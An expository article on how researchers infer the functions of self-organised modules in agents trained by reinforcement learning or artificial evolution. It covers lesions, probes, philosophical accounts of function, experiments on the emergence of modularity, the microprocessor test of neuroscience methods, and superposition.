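# Inferring the functions of self-organised modules in agents that learn by trial and error

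## What is a self-organised module, and what would it mean to know its function?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and acts in it. A backgammon program is an agent, and so is a simulated animal that looks for food. Many agents learn what to do from a score alone, and as they learn, some groups of their components take on specialised jobs that no engineer planned. These groups are self-organised modules. Working out what they do is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their behaviour. This is hard even in very small agents, partly because people mean several different things when they ask what a part is for.

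### Learning from a score

The part of the agent that learns is usually an artificial neural network. A policy network is one that turns the agent's observations into actions. Its smallest parts under study are its units, which may be single artificial neurons or larger components. In the simplest case a unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection that carried it (the weight), adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation:

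a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and f is the non-linear function. Training changes the weights. Activations change from moment to moment as the agent acts, and if the connections form loops they can also carry information about the past.

In trial-and-error learning, a system tries actions and receives only a score, never the correct action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes one kind, reinforcement learning, in which each action brings some reward or none, and the agent has to adjust its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent has to explore because nobody tells it which action was right. The agent's neural network typically outputs an estimated value or a probability for each available action, and the learning algorithm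 changes the weights so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. It often does this by backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how to adjust each weight.

The other kind is artificial evolution. *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents* (Ruppin, 2001) describes a typical experiment. A hundred simulated animals began with random networks, each in its own arena of 30 by 30 cells. Each arena held 250 pieces of poison, scattered everywhere, and 30 pieces of food, all in one corner. An animal lived for 150 steps, and its fitness score was the food it had eaten minus the poison. The program chose parents with a probability proportional to their fitness, recombined their lists of weights, and shifted 2% of the weights at random by up to 0.6 in either direction. It repeated this for 10,000 to 30,000 generations. The networks had 15 to 50 neurons, five of them sensors with no incoming connections,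 so a network of N neurons had N(N − 5) weights, from 150 to 2,250. In the evolved agents, one or a few neurons came to switch the animal between navigating and foraging, although the score had no term for such a switch.

Backpropagation computes an adjustment for every weight, whereas the evolutionary program received only one number per lifetime. A useless weight could therefore survive for many generations because it was in the same genome as good ones.

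A module therefore forms "without supervision" when nobody supplies the correct actions or labels the parts inside the network. This differs from unsupervised learning, where the algorithm receives only inputs and looks for structure in them, for example by sorting them into clusters. Here the agent also receives feedback, in the form of a reward or fitness score that somebody chose.

Many language models learn only partly by trial and error. Developers first train them to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in existing text, which supplies the right answer at every step, and then train them by reinforcement learning. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the common version, in which a second network provides the reward in place of human reviewers. Some modules in such a model may well have formed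 before the trial-and-error stage.

### Two ways to pick out a module

A module is a group of units that researchers treat as one part, either because the units are densely connected to each other and have few links to the rest of the network, or because they share a job. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections fall into dense groups with few links between them. Functional specialisation is the degree to which a module serves some tasks or subtasks and not others. Either kind of module is self-organised if it formed during training without anyone designing or labelling it.

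The two groupings may not match. A tightly wired cluster might take part in several tasks at different times, and units scattered across the network might together perform a single task. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that the obvious structural parts of a network, such as its neurons, often don't correspond to meaningful roles.

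Shibata (2017), in *Functions that Emerge through End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, takes the more radical position that a function that emerges through such training "cannot be localized clearly" in the network, and is only a label that helps people understand it. He trained networks from raw sensor signals to motor commands, with no designed modules in between. One agent had to catch a moving object that became invisible at random. An engineer would normally build separate components to estimate the object's motion, predict its path and plan the capture. Shibata built none of these and rewarded only the capture. The trained agent moved to the front of its range, waited for the object, and backed away with it as it came close. Even when the object vanished on the way, the agent usually behaved appropriately, as though it had a predictor. Shibata's evidence for this task is the agent's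 behaviour, which doesn't show whether a systematic search inside the network would have found a boundary between components.

Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. On this view, a division is good if it helps people understand, predict and change what the network does, and the best division for controlling an agent's outputs may not be the best for explaining how it copes with new situations.

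### Four meanings of "function"

Even when researchers have settled on a module, they still have much to find out about it, as an invented case shows. A simulated agent learned to gather food in an arena with patches of light and shade. Food lay everywhere, and the agent lost a point for every step it spent in the light. Researchers who do not know this history now study the agent in an arena that has no such penalty and where the food happens to lie only in the shade. They see that a group of its units becomes active whenever the agent comes near food, and they are tempted to call the group a food detector.

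The group's function may mean its **contribution** to performance. The standard way to measure this is a lesion, or ablation, which switches off or replaces part of the network to see what changes. If the intact agent eats twelve pieces of food per run and the lesioned agent eats five, the group contributes seven pieces per run, because it keeps the agent where the food is. In the training arena, the same lesion might have left the food count unchanged but made the agent lose points for standing in the light.

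They may mean what the group's activity **represents**. They would probably start with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. A probe for "food nearby" would do very well on this group, but it would mislead them, because the group responds to shade. If they moved the food into the light, the group would be inactive even with food nearby. Even a probe for the right quantity shows only that the information is present, whereas a representation in the sense that Williams and colleagues adopt has the job of carrying information that drives suitable behaviour. To test whether the agent uses the information, they would need an intervention, meaning any deliberate change to activations or weights made to test a causal claim (a lesion is one kind). *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers alter the parts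 of a supposed mechanism piece by piece to learn what each contributes. Here they could switch the group on in bright light and watch whether the agent slows down.

Or they may mean the **computation** that the group carries out. In this agent, the group averages the light sensor's readings over the last five steps and, when the average drops below a threshold, weakens the signal that moves the agent forward. We can describe this operation without referring to food or safety, and the same operation could make a robot stop at a dark line on the floor.

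Finally, they may want to know the group's **origin**, the reason training kept it. Slowing down in the shade saved the agent points that it would have lost in the light, and food played no part in this. "Food detector" is therefore wrong as a description of the group's representation, computation or origin. It describes the group's contribution loosely at best, and only in one arena.

Biologists draw similar distinctions. *Four notions of biological function* (Wouters, 2002) separates what an item does by itself, its role in a complex capacity of the organism, the advantage of its having one character rather than another, and the effect for which selection favoured it. The list has no separate category for representation, but it usefully divides contribution into role and advantage. The seven pieces of food are an advantage, and keeping the agent in the shade, where the food is, is a role.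 The lesion by itself gives only the number of pieces.

### Causal roles and selected effects

Philosophers have worked out two of these meanings in detail. The causal-role account, which corresponds to contribution, comes from *Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975). Cummins argued that naming a part's function explains how the containing system manages to do something, and he rejected the assumption that the point is to explain why the part is there. On his definition, a part has the function of doing F, relative to an analysis of some capacity of the system, if the part can do F and the analysis adequately explains the capacity partly by citing the part's ability to do F. His model is an assembly line, which can build the product because each station can perform a simpler task and the stations work in a certain order.

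A function is always relative to the capacity that someone wants to explain. Hearts both pump and make noise, and the noise would count as their function in an explanation of how the circulatory system produces its sounds. Cummins replies that such an analysis is of little interest, because the capacities of the parts are hardly simpler than the capacity of the whole, or different from it in kind. Explaining an agent's foraging by a "foraging module" has the same problem. Breaking foraging down into a running average, a threshold and a brake on forward movement explains a good deal more.

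The other consequence is that a part can have a function without being necessary. A person's left kidney removes waste from the blood, although the right one could normally do this alone. Cummins used the kidney as a counterexample to Ernest Nagel's earlier analysis, which required a part's function to be a necessary contribution. Similarly, when several modules can do the same job (redundancy), removing one may change nothing, so a lesion without an effect doesn't show that the module was doing nothing.

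The selected-effect account bases function on origin. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. This definition is too broad. A small rock in a stream may stay put only because it props up a larger one, but few people would call that its function. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, ties function to a particular kind of history. Roughly, an item has a "proper function" if it is a copy of earlier items that did something, and it exists because they did it. (She adds a clause for things that such items produce in turn.) A defective can opener therefore still has the function of opening cans, whereas Cummins's account requires an item to be capable of performing its function. Her most provocative case is an exact double of a living person, formed by cosmic accident, whose heart would pump blood but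 have no proper function.

Two agents could have identical weights even if one was trained and the other was produced by chance by a random number generator. They would respond in the same way to every lesion and intervention, but only the trained agent would have parts with selected effects. The finished weights alone can therefore provide evidence of a module's origin but cannot prove it. Millikan considers such evidence very good in practice, because nothing so intricately organised has ever been found without the right sort of history.

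Whether training is the right sort of history depends on the method. Artificial evolution fits easily, since an evolved agent's weights descend from those of parents that reproduced because of their scores. Reinforcement learning copies no genomes, but Garson argues in *Functions and Populations* (2024) that copying is unnecessary. On this account, a function is an activity that caused a trait's differential reproduction or retention in a population, so trial-and-error learning qualifies. In an earlier paper, Garson gives the example of an animal that tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, gets a food pellet for pulling the lever, and then pulls it more often.

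This suits an agent's actions better than its units, because the agent tries rival actions and reward favours some over others. Backpropagation, however, adjusts the weights of one network together, so it is not obvious what population of rivals a module could be outlasting. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) still counts gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts weights by small amounts in the direction that most reduces error, as a form of selection. It considers the objection that the gradient biases the variation, so that the changes are not completely random. That seems a smaller problem than the lack of an obvious population of rivals, because a module can owe its survival to its effects whether or not it arose by chance.

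In a later essay, *Biofunctions* (2002), Millikan calls argument over the one correct analysis of function "quite pointless" and finds a use for both notions. The practical danger is mistaking evidence for one for evidence of the other. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, describes how this could happen. Some components of a model might specialise in grammar early on, then become vestigial, like the human tailbone, as the model gradually develops a more complex representation that no longer relies on them. By then, they might have become entangled with other parts of the network that generate and cancel noise. Lesioning them would upset that balance and could reduce performance, leading researchers to conclude that the model still depended on them for grammar. Other structures may be spandrels, the biologists' word for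 side effects that selection never favoured. In *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient, Saphra criticises methods that examine only the final state of a model, and proposes studying the training process as well. Studying the foraging agent's training would have led the researchers to the penalty for light.

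## When does trial-and-error learning produce specialised modules?

An agent trained on a single score sometimes develops specialised parts, and sometimes performs just as well without them. Researchers have identified several conditions that make specialised parts more likely, mostly through experiments on very small networks. Some of the most informative experiments used labelled data instead of a score, so their results may not apply to agents that learn by trial and error.

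### How one score can divide the work

Trial-and-error learning can turn small random differences between units into a division of labour. Suppose an agent gains a point for each piece of food it eats and loses a point for each piece of poison. Its weights start out random, so some units happen to respond to poison slightly more than others do. If these units make the agent turn away from poison a little more often, it loses fewer points, and training strengthens the connections that produced the turn. As the agent gets better at avoiding poison, most further improvement has to come from finding food. Altering the poison units to help with this would make the agent start eating poison again, so training is more likely to adapt units that have so far done little, since changing them loses no points.

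However, the score does not require this outcome, because an agent whose units all did a little of both jobs would earn just as many points if it ate the same things. Suppose a unit outputs ax + by, where x and y are incoming numbers and a and b are weights, and the agent scores best when the output equals x. If x and y are equal throughout training, any two weights that add up to 1 will work: 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or even 3 and −2. If x and y sometimes differ, only a = 1 and b = 0 will work, which removes the connection from y. A penalty for each connection would also remove one of the two, but if x and y were always equal, it could be either one. Whether the unit ends up with one recognisable job therefore depends on the environment and the penalty for connections, as well as on the score.

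### Changing goals and costly connections

Experiments in artificial evolution have tested both influences on the same task. A network receives eight inputs representing the pixels of a tiny retina. Certain patterns on the left half count as objects, as do some slightly different patterns on the right half. The network must determine whether both sides contain an object. An engineer would probably build a detector for each side and a unit that combines their outputs.

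In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Kashtan and Alon evolved networks while repeatedly changing the goal, each time combining the same subproblems in a different way. In the retina task, for example, the goal can change from detecting whether there is an object on both sides to detecting whether there is one on either side. The networks evolved a module for each subproblem and adapted quickly to each new goal by forming new connections between the modules. When the goal stays constant, networks usually become less modular. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007), this happens even to a network that starts out modular, because it soon acquires connections that raise its fitness but reduce its modularity.

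Kashtan and Alon suggest that repeated changes lead the population to a region of possible networks where good solutions to all the goals lie close together. Such networks would be modular because modularity reduces the number of changes needed to switch goals. If a network has two separate detectors, going from "both" to "either" requires a change only where their outputs meet. In a non-modular network, the same weights may affect both detection and combination, so more of them have to change. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, captured the effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations. The model also offers a possible explanation for why evolution can be much faster under such changing goals than under a constant one.

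It is unclear how many real environments change in this way, or change often enough. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, raised this doubt and tested whether modules are instead a by-product of keeping connections few and short. They kept the retina task constant and ran evolution 50 times with selection for correct answers alone. In another 50 runs, they also selected for a low connection cost, the summed squared length of all connections. They let this cost affect selection only a quarter of the time, because performance presumably matters more in nature.

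A common index, Q, measures structural modularity. It takes the best division of the network into groups and compares the share of connections inside the groups with the share expected if the connections were random. After 25,000 generations, Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. In 39% of the runs with the cost, the network contained a pair of units that solved the left and right subproblems perfectly, while no network without the cost had such a pair.

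The modular networks also performed better. The median network evolved with a connection cost classified every pattern correctly, compared with 98% of patterns for the median network evolved without one. When Clune and colleagues changed the task for perfect networks from "both" to "either", those evolved with a connection cost typically adapted in 3 generations, and the others in 65.

Selection for correct answers didn't produce modules by itself because a population could do well without becoming modular. A search for the best network at each combination of modularity and connection cost found networks that performed perfectly throughout the range, including many with low modularity and high connection costs. Good performance went with high modularity only among the networks with the lowest connection costs.

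Two of their results should make researchers careful about inferring a module's function from its wiring. Even with the connection cost, 44% of the runs did not produce the division an engineer would expect, between the left inputs and the right ones. The cost also made networks more modular on a task that needed information from the whole retina at once, so dense groups of units can form even when the task has no natural subtasks.

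Another evolutionary account requires neither changing goals nor a penalty on connections. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* (2010), a study of gene networks, proposes that modules arise when one genotype has to produce new patterns of activity while preserving old ones. If the same genes governed all the patterns, each new pattern would interfere with the others. Many agents seem to be in a similar position, since one set of weights has to produce different behaviour in different situations.

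### Modular wiring without specialisation

All these explanations leave open whether the modules in a network with modular wiring will do different jobs. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built the wiring themselves so that they could control it. Their basic network had two subnetworks of 25 units each, with dense connections inside each subnetwork and an adjustable number between them. Each subnetwork received an image of one handwritten digit. Which of the two digits was the correct answer depended on whether they had the same parity (both odd or both even). A subnetwork could therefore recognise its own digit and needed only one bit of information about the other, its parity.

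If p is the fraction of possible connections between the subnetworks that actually exist, structural modularity in this design is:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when every unit has a connection to every other and approaches 0.5 as the links between the subnetworks disappear.

Béna and Goodman measured functional specialisation in three ways. They trained probes to identify each digit from the activity of one subnetwork. They lesioned one subnetwork at a time and recorded how much harder it became to identify each digit from what remained. And they checked whether a subnetwork's activity stayed similar when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. They rescaled each measure so that 0 meant no relationship to the digit and 1 a perfect one. A subnetwork's specialisation, F, was its value for one digit minus its value for the other, and the specialisation of the whole network was:

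F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2

where F₀ and F₁ belong to the two subnetworks. If each subnetwork scores 1 for its own digit and 0.2 for the other, F₀ is 0.8, F₁ is −0.8 and the network's specialisation is 0.8. If both subnetworks identify both digits perfectly, it is zero.

The three measures showed the same trend. Even when Q was above 0.4, the subnetworks were only weakly specialised, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q came close to its maximum. The formula helps to explain this. When Q is 0.4, about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction remain, which is plenty for a task that requires one bit, so subnetworks that look almost separate can still share nearly all their information. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2023) makes a related point about machine learning systems built from modules, whose design ensures that the modules can be combined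 but not that they specialise.

Separable features in the environment did encourage specialisation. Béna and Goodman varied how often the two digits were the same. When they usually matched, the subnetworks hardly specialised, because recognising one digit revealed the other, as with x and y above. Specialisation was stronger when the two subnetworks received letters from separate sets, so learning to read one set helped less with the other.

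Scarce resources also encouraged specialisation. When each subnetwork saw only its own digit, specialisation depended most on the number of connections between them, because information about the other digit could arrive only through those connections. Size mattered most when both subnetworks saw both digits, and they specialised at about the size where one subnetwork was too small to recognise both digits by itself. If this holds for larger networks, an agent with many spare units is under little pressure to develop clean modules, and engineers often give agents more units than the task needs.

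The arrangement of the outputs also made a difference. In one version, each subnetwork produced its own answer, and the network used the more confident one. Often one subnetwork made all the decisions and the other only supplied information. This scored as low specialisation because the deciding subnetwork needed information about both digits. But deciding and informing are different jobs, as Béna and Goodman acknowledge. Their measures were based only on which digit each subnetwork handled, so they could not detect this or any other kind of division.

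A subnetwork's specialisation could also change over time. When the subnetworks had many connections between them, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to exchange signals. In another test, the digits appeared out of noise at random times. Both subnetworks specialised in the first digit while it was the only one visible, but when the other appeared, each at first specialised in its own digit. A researcher who recorded the same subnetwork at two moments could therefore assign it two different functions.

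### Activity can separate before wiring

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* (Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti, 2025) cites a well-known example of functional groups forming in a network with no imposed overall organisation. Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a simple recurrent network (one whose connections form loops) on many cognitive tasks. By analysing and lesioning its units, they found clusters that had specialised in different parts of the work. The demands of the tasks seem to have been enough to produce this specialisation.

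Tomoda and colleagues then studied whether activity or wiring separates into modules first. Their recurrent network had to remember two bits, each switched on or off by brief pulses. They split its units into two equal groups in advance and added a penalty for mutual information, which measures how much one group's activity reveals about the other's. The penalty favoured independent activity in the two groups but did not specify which group should remember which bit.

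The modularity score Q was calculated twice, once from the correlations between the units' activities and once from the weights. In the ten runs where the wiring became clearly modular, the activity separated into modules within the first 300 training steps, and the weights followed more gradually. The activity also separated first in another task, where the network had to separate two mixed signals.

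Activity may have changed first largely because the penalty acted directly on it. A penalty on connections, like the one Clune and colleagues used, might well make the connections change first. The result still shows that functional groups can exist before anyone could find them in the weights.

In the other ten runs on the memory task, the weights never formed clear groups. Tomoda and colleagues describe these as cases of functional specialisation without matching structure. In the one run they analyse in detail, however, one group handled both bits and the other produced little more than noise, which kept the mutual information low without dividing the work.

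The comparison networks had no such penalty. All 20 learned the memory task, and their average error (0.166) was not significantly different from that of the networks with the penalty (0.146). Most of their units responded to both bits, so a network can solve a task with two separable halves without separating them internally.

Scarcity also mattered in the signal task, where Tomoda and colleagues normally penalised large weights. When they removed the penalty, the modularity of the wiring fell from 0.088 to 0.013, but the modularity of the activity stayed at about 0.38. Pressure to keep the groups independent was enough to separate their activity, but it had little effect on the wiring without the weight penalty.

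### Functions that nobody specified

Béna and Goodman, Tomoda and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all trained their networks on the correct outputs. Béna and Goodman warn that other ways of learning could give different results. The evolutionary experiments did use trial-and-error learning, but their networks answered questions about eight pixels rather than acting in an environment, and the answers had no effect on their next inputs.

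For agents trained by reinforcement learning, there is better evidence that functions emerge than that they settle in separate modules. Shibata lists many cases besides the agent that caught an invisible object. One agent could do its task with any pairing of its two kinds of sensors and two kinds of motors. After learning three of the four pairings, it learned the last one much faster. This suggests that the network had developed an intermediate stage that worked for both sensors, although faster learning alone doesn't show where in the network that stage was. Another agent, when something unexpected happened, went back to check the previous stage of its task without being told to. By 2017 Shibata had not seen these networks develop anything like thinking or symbol processing that required several steps.

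Cho, Lee and Yoon (2021), in *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification*, looked inside the network for the function they hoped to find. Their simulated animal received one point for every step it survived. At each step it saw a handwritten digit that stood for a predator, prey, rotten food or nothing, and it could stay, run or eat. The researchers assigned two random digits to each category, so a 3 and a 7 might both mean "predator". The animal could also die of hunger or sickness, but it was given its hunger and sickness levels only at the start and had to keep track of them afterwards.

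One part of the network reduced each image to four numbers. The agent was given no category labels, but after training, Cho and colleagues used a probe to read the category from these numbers with about 94% accuracy on test images. The accuracy was similar under four different assignments of digits to categories. Digits in the same category need not look alike, so the grouping must have come from what they meant for the animal's survival.

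The image-processing part also developed its function less fully when the rest of the agent had less information. Cho and colleagues trained a version with the same image-processing part but no information about hunger or sickness. It survived for fewer than 20 steps on average, compared with about 40 for the best agents, and the probe's accuracy fell to about 76%. The researchers think this happened because the agent never learned how its environment worked.

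The experiment is less informative about where modules come from, because Cho and colleagues laid out the parts themselves. Images could reach the rest of the network only through those four numbers. A separate recurrent part, intended to keep track of hunger and sickness, had two outputs, one for each. The parts learned their functions from reward, but the designers had already separated them and given them outputs that suited those functions.

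### Modules with rewards of their own

In all these reinforcement learning experiments, one reward served the whole agent. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposes to give each module its own reward and the network as a whole none. The rewards would be intrinsic, meaning that each module would compute its reward from its own experience, for instance from how much its predictions had improved. Every module would be a small recurrent network that updates its state according to the rule:

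hᵢ(t + 1) = F(hᵢ(t), oᵢ(t), mᵢ(t))

Here hᵢ is the state of module i, oᵢ is what it observes, mᵢ is the messages it receives from other modules, and F is a function that training adjusts. Backpropagation would not pass between modules, so no module's weights would change directly to suit another module's reward.

In the main version, all modules would have the same weights, much as the cells of a body have the same genome. Any differences between their roles would have to come from their states, their inputs and their positions in the network. Belikov would compare this with a version in which each module has its own weights, which should make specialisation easier. He also plans to compare modules that can't communicate, modules that send messages to their neighbours, and modules that share a narrow channel reaching all of them. The modules might jointly steer one body through a maze, or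 each might control one of several predators hunting the same prey.

As of September 2026, Belikov had not carried out these experiments, which would test whether stable, complementary roles appear even when no reward depends on the performance of the whole. If such roles did appear in modules with identical weights, inspecting the weights could not show which module did what, so researchers would have to observe the modules in operation.

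## Why does a complete record of internal states not reveal what a module does?

Researchers who study evolved agents know every connection in the network, can record every activation, and can rerun an agent's life as often as they like, but Ruppin still considered it very difficult to understand how "small, fully transparent" agents process information. He described evolved networks of three to five neurons that controlled walking. Researchers analysed these networks by looking for groups of neurons that switched together from one nearly stable state to another. They could assign each group a function in some networks but not in others, and they found no way to divide some of the five-neuron networks into functional parts.

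It is hard to tell from such cases whether the methods failed or there was nothing to find. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers can try the methods on a machine whose parts have known functions.

### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches) were connected, accurately enough for a simulated chip to run old video games. The simulation generated about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, including the state of every transistor. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games,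 so Jonas and Kording studied only how the chip started each one.

Engineers understand this chip thoroughly. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by sending two stored numbers to a circuit that adds them. The adder is made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A successful analysis would have recovered at least part of this hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording lesioned each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. The rest had no effect. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, by the usual reasoning, that some of the 186 are "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors belong to circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, and one game presumably needed an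 operation during start-up that the other two did not. The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game needed in order to start, but sorting transistors by game does not describe what they do.

Neuroscientists also study a neuron's tuning, or how its activity varies with some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, probably because activity and brightness both differed between stages of the game. Yet the five they present had no direct role in setting brightness. Brown (2014) had imagined a similar mistake in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, where a neurophysiologist finds a spot in a computer that responds to certain numbers and concludes that the region represents numbers. The spot is part of the arithmetic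 unit and responds whenever one particular binary digit is active.

The correlations were no more informative. Most pairs among 64 transistors were very weakly correlated, which suggested that the transistors were independent, but a model that assumed independence badly mispredicted how many would switch on together. Recordings from brains show the same combination, so it can't be a sign of anything specific to brains. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity within regions of the chip, they found rhythms much like brain waves, but the chip's rhythms were by-products of the computation.

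They also tested whether past activity in one region helped predict later activity in another, a method called Granger causality. It correctly detected that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of arithmetic. However, when the chip ran Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and when it ran Donkey Kong, the method wrongly indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder.

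Analysing the wiring worked somewhat better. An algorithm grouped the transistors around three registers by their connections, which separated those that store a state from those that mostly invert a signal. This was still far from explaining how the chip works.

Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction, which summarises many signals as a few patterns. They reduced the activity of all the transistors during Space Invaders to six patterns and compared these with 25 known signals. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading memory and writing to it. Both signals matter to the chip, but finding them doesn't explain how it adds or decodes. They could name the patterns only because they already had the list of signals. They also chose six patterns by hand because that number gave the most interpretable results.

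Jonas and Kording blame their failure partly on the behaviours, which were few and mixed many operations together. Lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, such as the same addition, at every step. Knowing that the chip contained adders would also have helped, because Jonas and Kording could have searched for them.

### How far the comparison applies to learned networks

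Michael Lewicki, an expert on neural processing, told Communications of the ACM that he agreed with the point, but that one group's failure did not mean a whole field would fail after decades of developing specialised tools. Jonas and Kording claim only that neuroscientists would not understand a processor with their current approaches, and they propose the chip as a test for better ones.

A neuroscientist's essay, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, objects to comparing neural networks with computer chips. Engineers deliberately keep the layers of a computer independent so that the same program can run on different hardware. Transistor designers hardly had to think about games, so there is little reason for one transistor's state to match anything in a game. Training a neural network, by contrast, adjusts its parts together to improve the behaviour of the whole, so its internal states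 are more likely to follow things that matter for that behaviour. As evidence, the essay notes that researchers have found many interpretable units in language models and can change the models' behaviour predictably by altering them. The survival agent of Cho and colleagues also fits this argument, since a probe could read "predator" or "prey" from just four of its internal numbers.

This is a good reason to expect correlations to be useful more often in learned networks than in processors. Any particular correlation can still mislead, as with the supposed food detector that responded to shade. By the essay's own account, finding and steering such units also falls well short of explaining step by step how a network produces its output. Even for language models, current explanations typically cover only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons, according to *Understanding Large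 Language Models* (2026).

### There is no design to compare with

In one way, learned networks are harder to study than the chip. Jonas and Kording could recognise their mistakes because the engineers who designed the chip knew how it worked. Nobody has a comparable account of how a self-organised module works. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand this code, but they can't tell from it which of the millions of trained weights help tell a cat from a dog.

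Researchers may even know everything that happened during training. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) observes that researchers have the connections, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and all the training examples for deep networks, but still have to ask what it would mean to understand such a network.

Lillicrap and Kording suspect that some trained networks have no short description. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has reduced Go to a short list of rules, and a network that plays Go well has to reflect the game's complexity. Most of what such a network contains comes from the world rather than from the training code. If they are right, a correct account of the network might be too long for anyone to grasp.

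This argument is weaker for an agent with a handful of neurons, but a small agent has no blueprint either, and its task is a poor substitute for one. Suppose two agents earn the same score for returning to a nest. One keeps track of its steps and turns, while the other heads for a light above the nest. Both are scored by the same rule, so we can't tell from the rule which agent has a module for counting steps. Ruppin reports a real case in which evolved networks with many different architectures produced similar walking.

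### Activity is different from influence

A very active unit may have much less effect than a nearly inactive one. Suppose an agent's speed is 100a + 0.01b, where a and b are the activations of two units. If a varies between 0 and 0.01 and b varies between 0 and 10, a can change the speed by 1, but b can change it by only 0.1. In a plot of the two activations, b would look far more important.

Here the weights are enough to correct the mistake. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the later processing is more complicated. It measures a part's influence by its Shapley value, which is the average amount the part adds to the output over all orders in which the parts could be switched on. The parts' Shapley values add up to the output of the whole.

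In the first experiment, 30 waves fed into a single artificial neuron. When the neuron added them, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave. When it doubled the sum, each contribution was twice as large. When it passed the sum through the function tanh, which compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1, the contributions changed shape, and their relationship to the waves was no longer simple.

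For example, if two inputs are both 1, the output is tanh(2), or about 0.96. The input added first contributes 0.76 and the other contributes 0.20, so each has a Shapley value of 0.48. If the second input is −1 instead, the output is 0, and the first input contributes 0.76 in either order. The first input's activity is 1 in both cases, but its contribution depends on the other input.

Fakhar and colleagues then studied a network of 36 units whose connections formed loops and were random and fixed. They trained only the weights leading to the output, using linear regression, so that the network would continue a chaotic sequence of numbers. After training, they lesioned many combinations of units and calculated each unit's contribution to the output at every moment.

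Unit 32 made a large contribution even though its activation stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007. Across the network, the correlation between a unit's activity and its contribution could be positive, negative or close to zero, and three units that represented these cases had very similar activity. The unit with the largest output weight varied little in its activity but a lot in its contribution, and the unit with the smallest weight did the reverse. This pattern with the weights held across 50 random seeds. Activity and contribution were also mismatched in a second network, which produced waves of a requested frequency.

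Some of this mismatch is only a matter of scale, as with 100a and 0.01b, and anyone who knows the output weights can correct for it. But each unit also affects the output by changing the activity of other units, which its own output weight doesn't capture. In the main analysis, Fakhar and colleagues retrained the output weights after each lesion to keep the network stable, so a unit's measured contribution depends partly on how well the other units could replace it. The network did not learn by trial and error, and its internal connections were never trained. The experiment therefore shows that activity can be a very poor guide to influence, but not how often this happens in trained agents.

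### Units with several jobs

A function may be spread over many units, and each of those units may take part in several functions. Suppose an agent has only two units with which to register food, poison and walls. It could use these pairs of activations:

- food: (1, 0)
- poison: (−0.5, 0.87)
- wall: (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect poison, a later unit multiplies the first activation by −0.5 and the second by 0.87, and adds the results. The total is about 1 for poison and −0.5 for food or a wall. Corresponding sums detect food and walls. If two of the three things are present, their activations add up and the later units can still identify both. If all three are present, the activations cancel out and the agent registers nothing. The arrangement works well as long as all three rarely appear together.

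In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping patterns of activation. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* lists superposition among researchers' discoveries about how neural networks store information. In the example, the first unit responds to food, poison and walls, so no single label fits it. A lesion that sets the second unit to zero leaves poison and walls with the same activations, and the agent starts to confuse them. The second unit supplies only half of the activation pattern for each, so neither "poison detector" nor "wall detector" describes it accurately.

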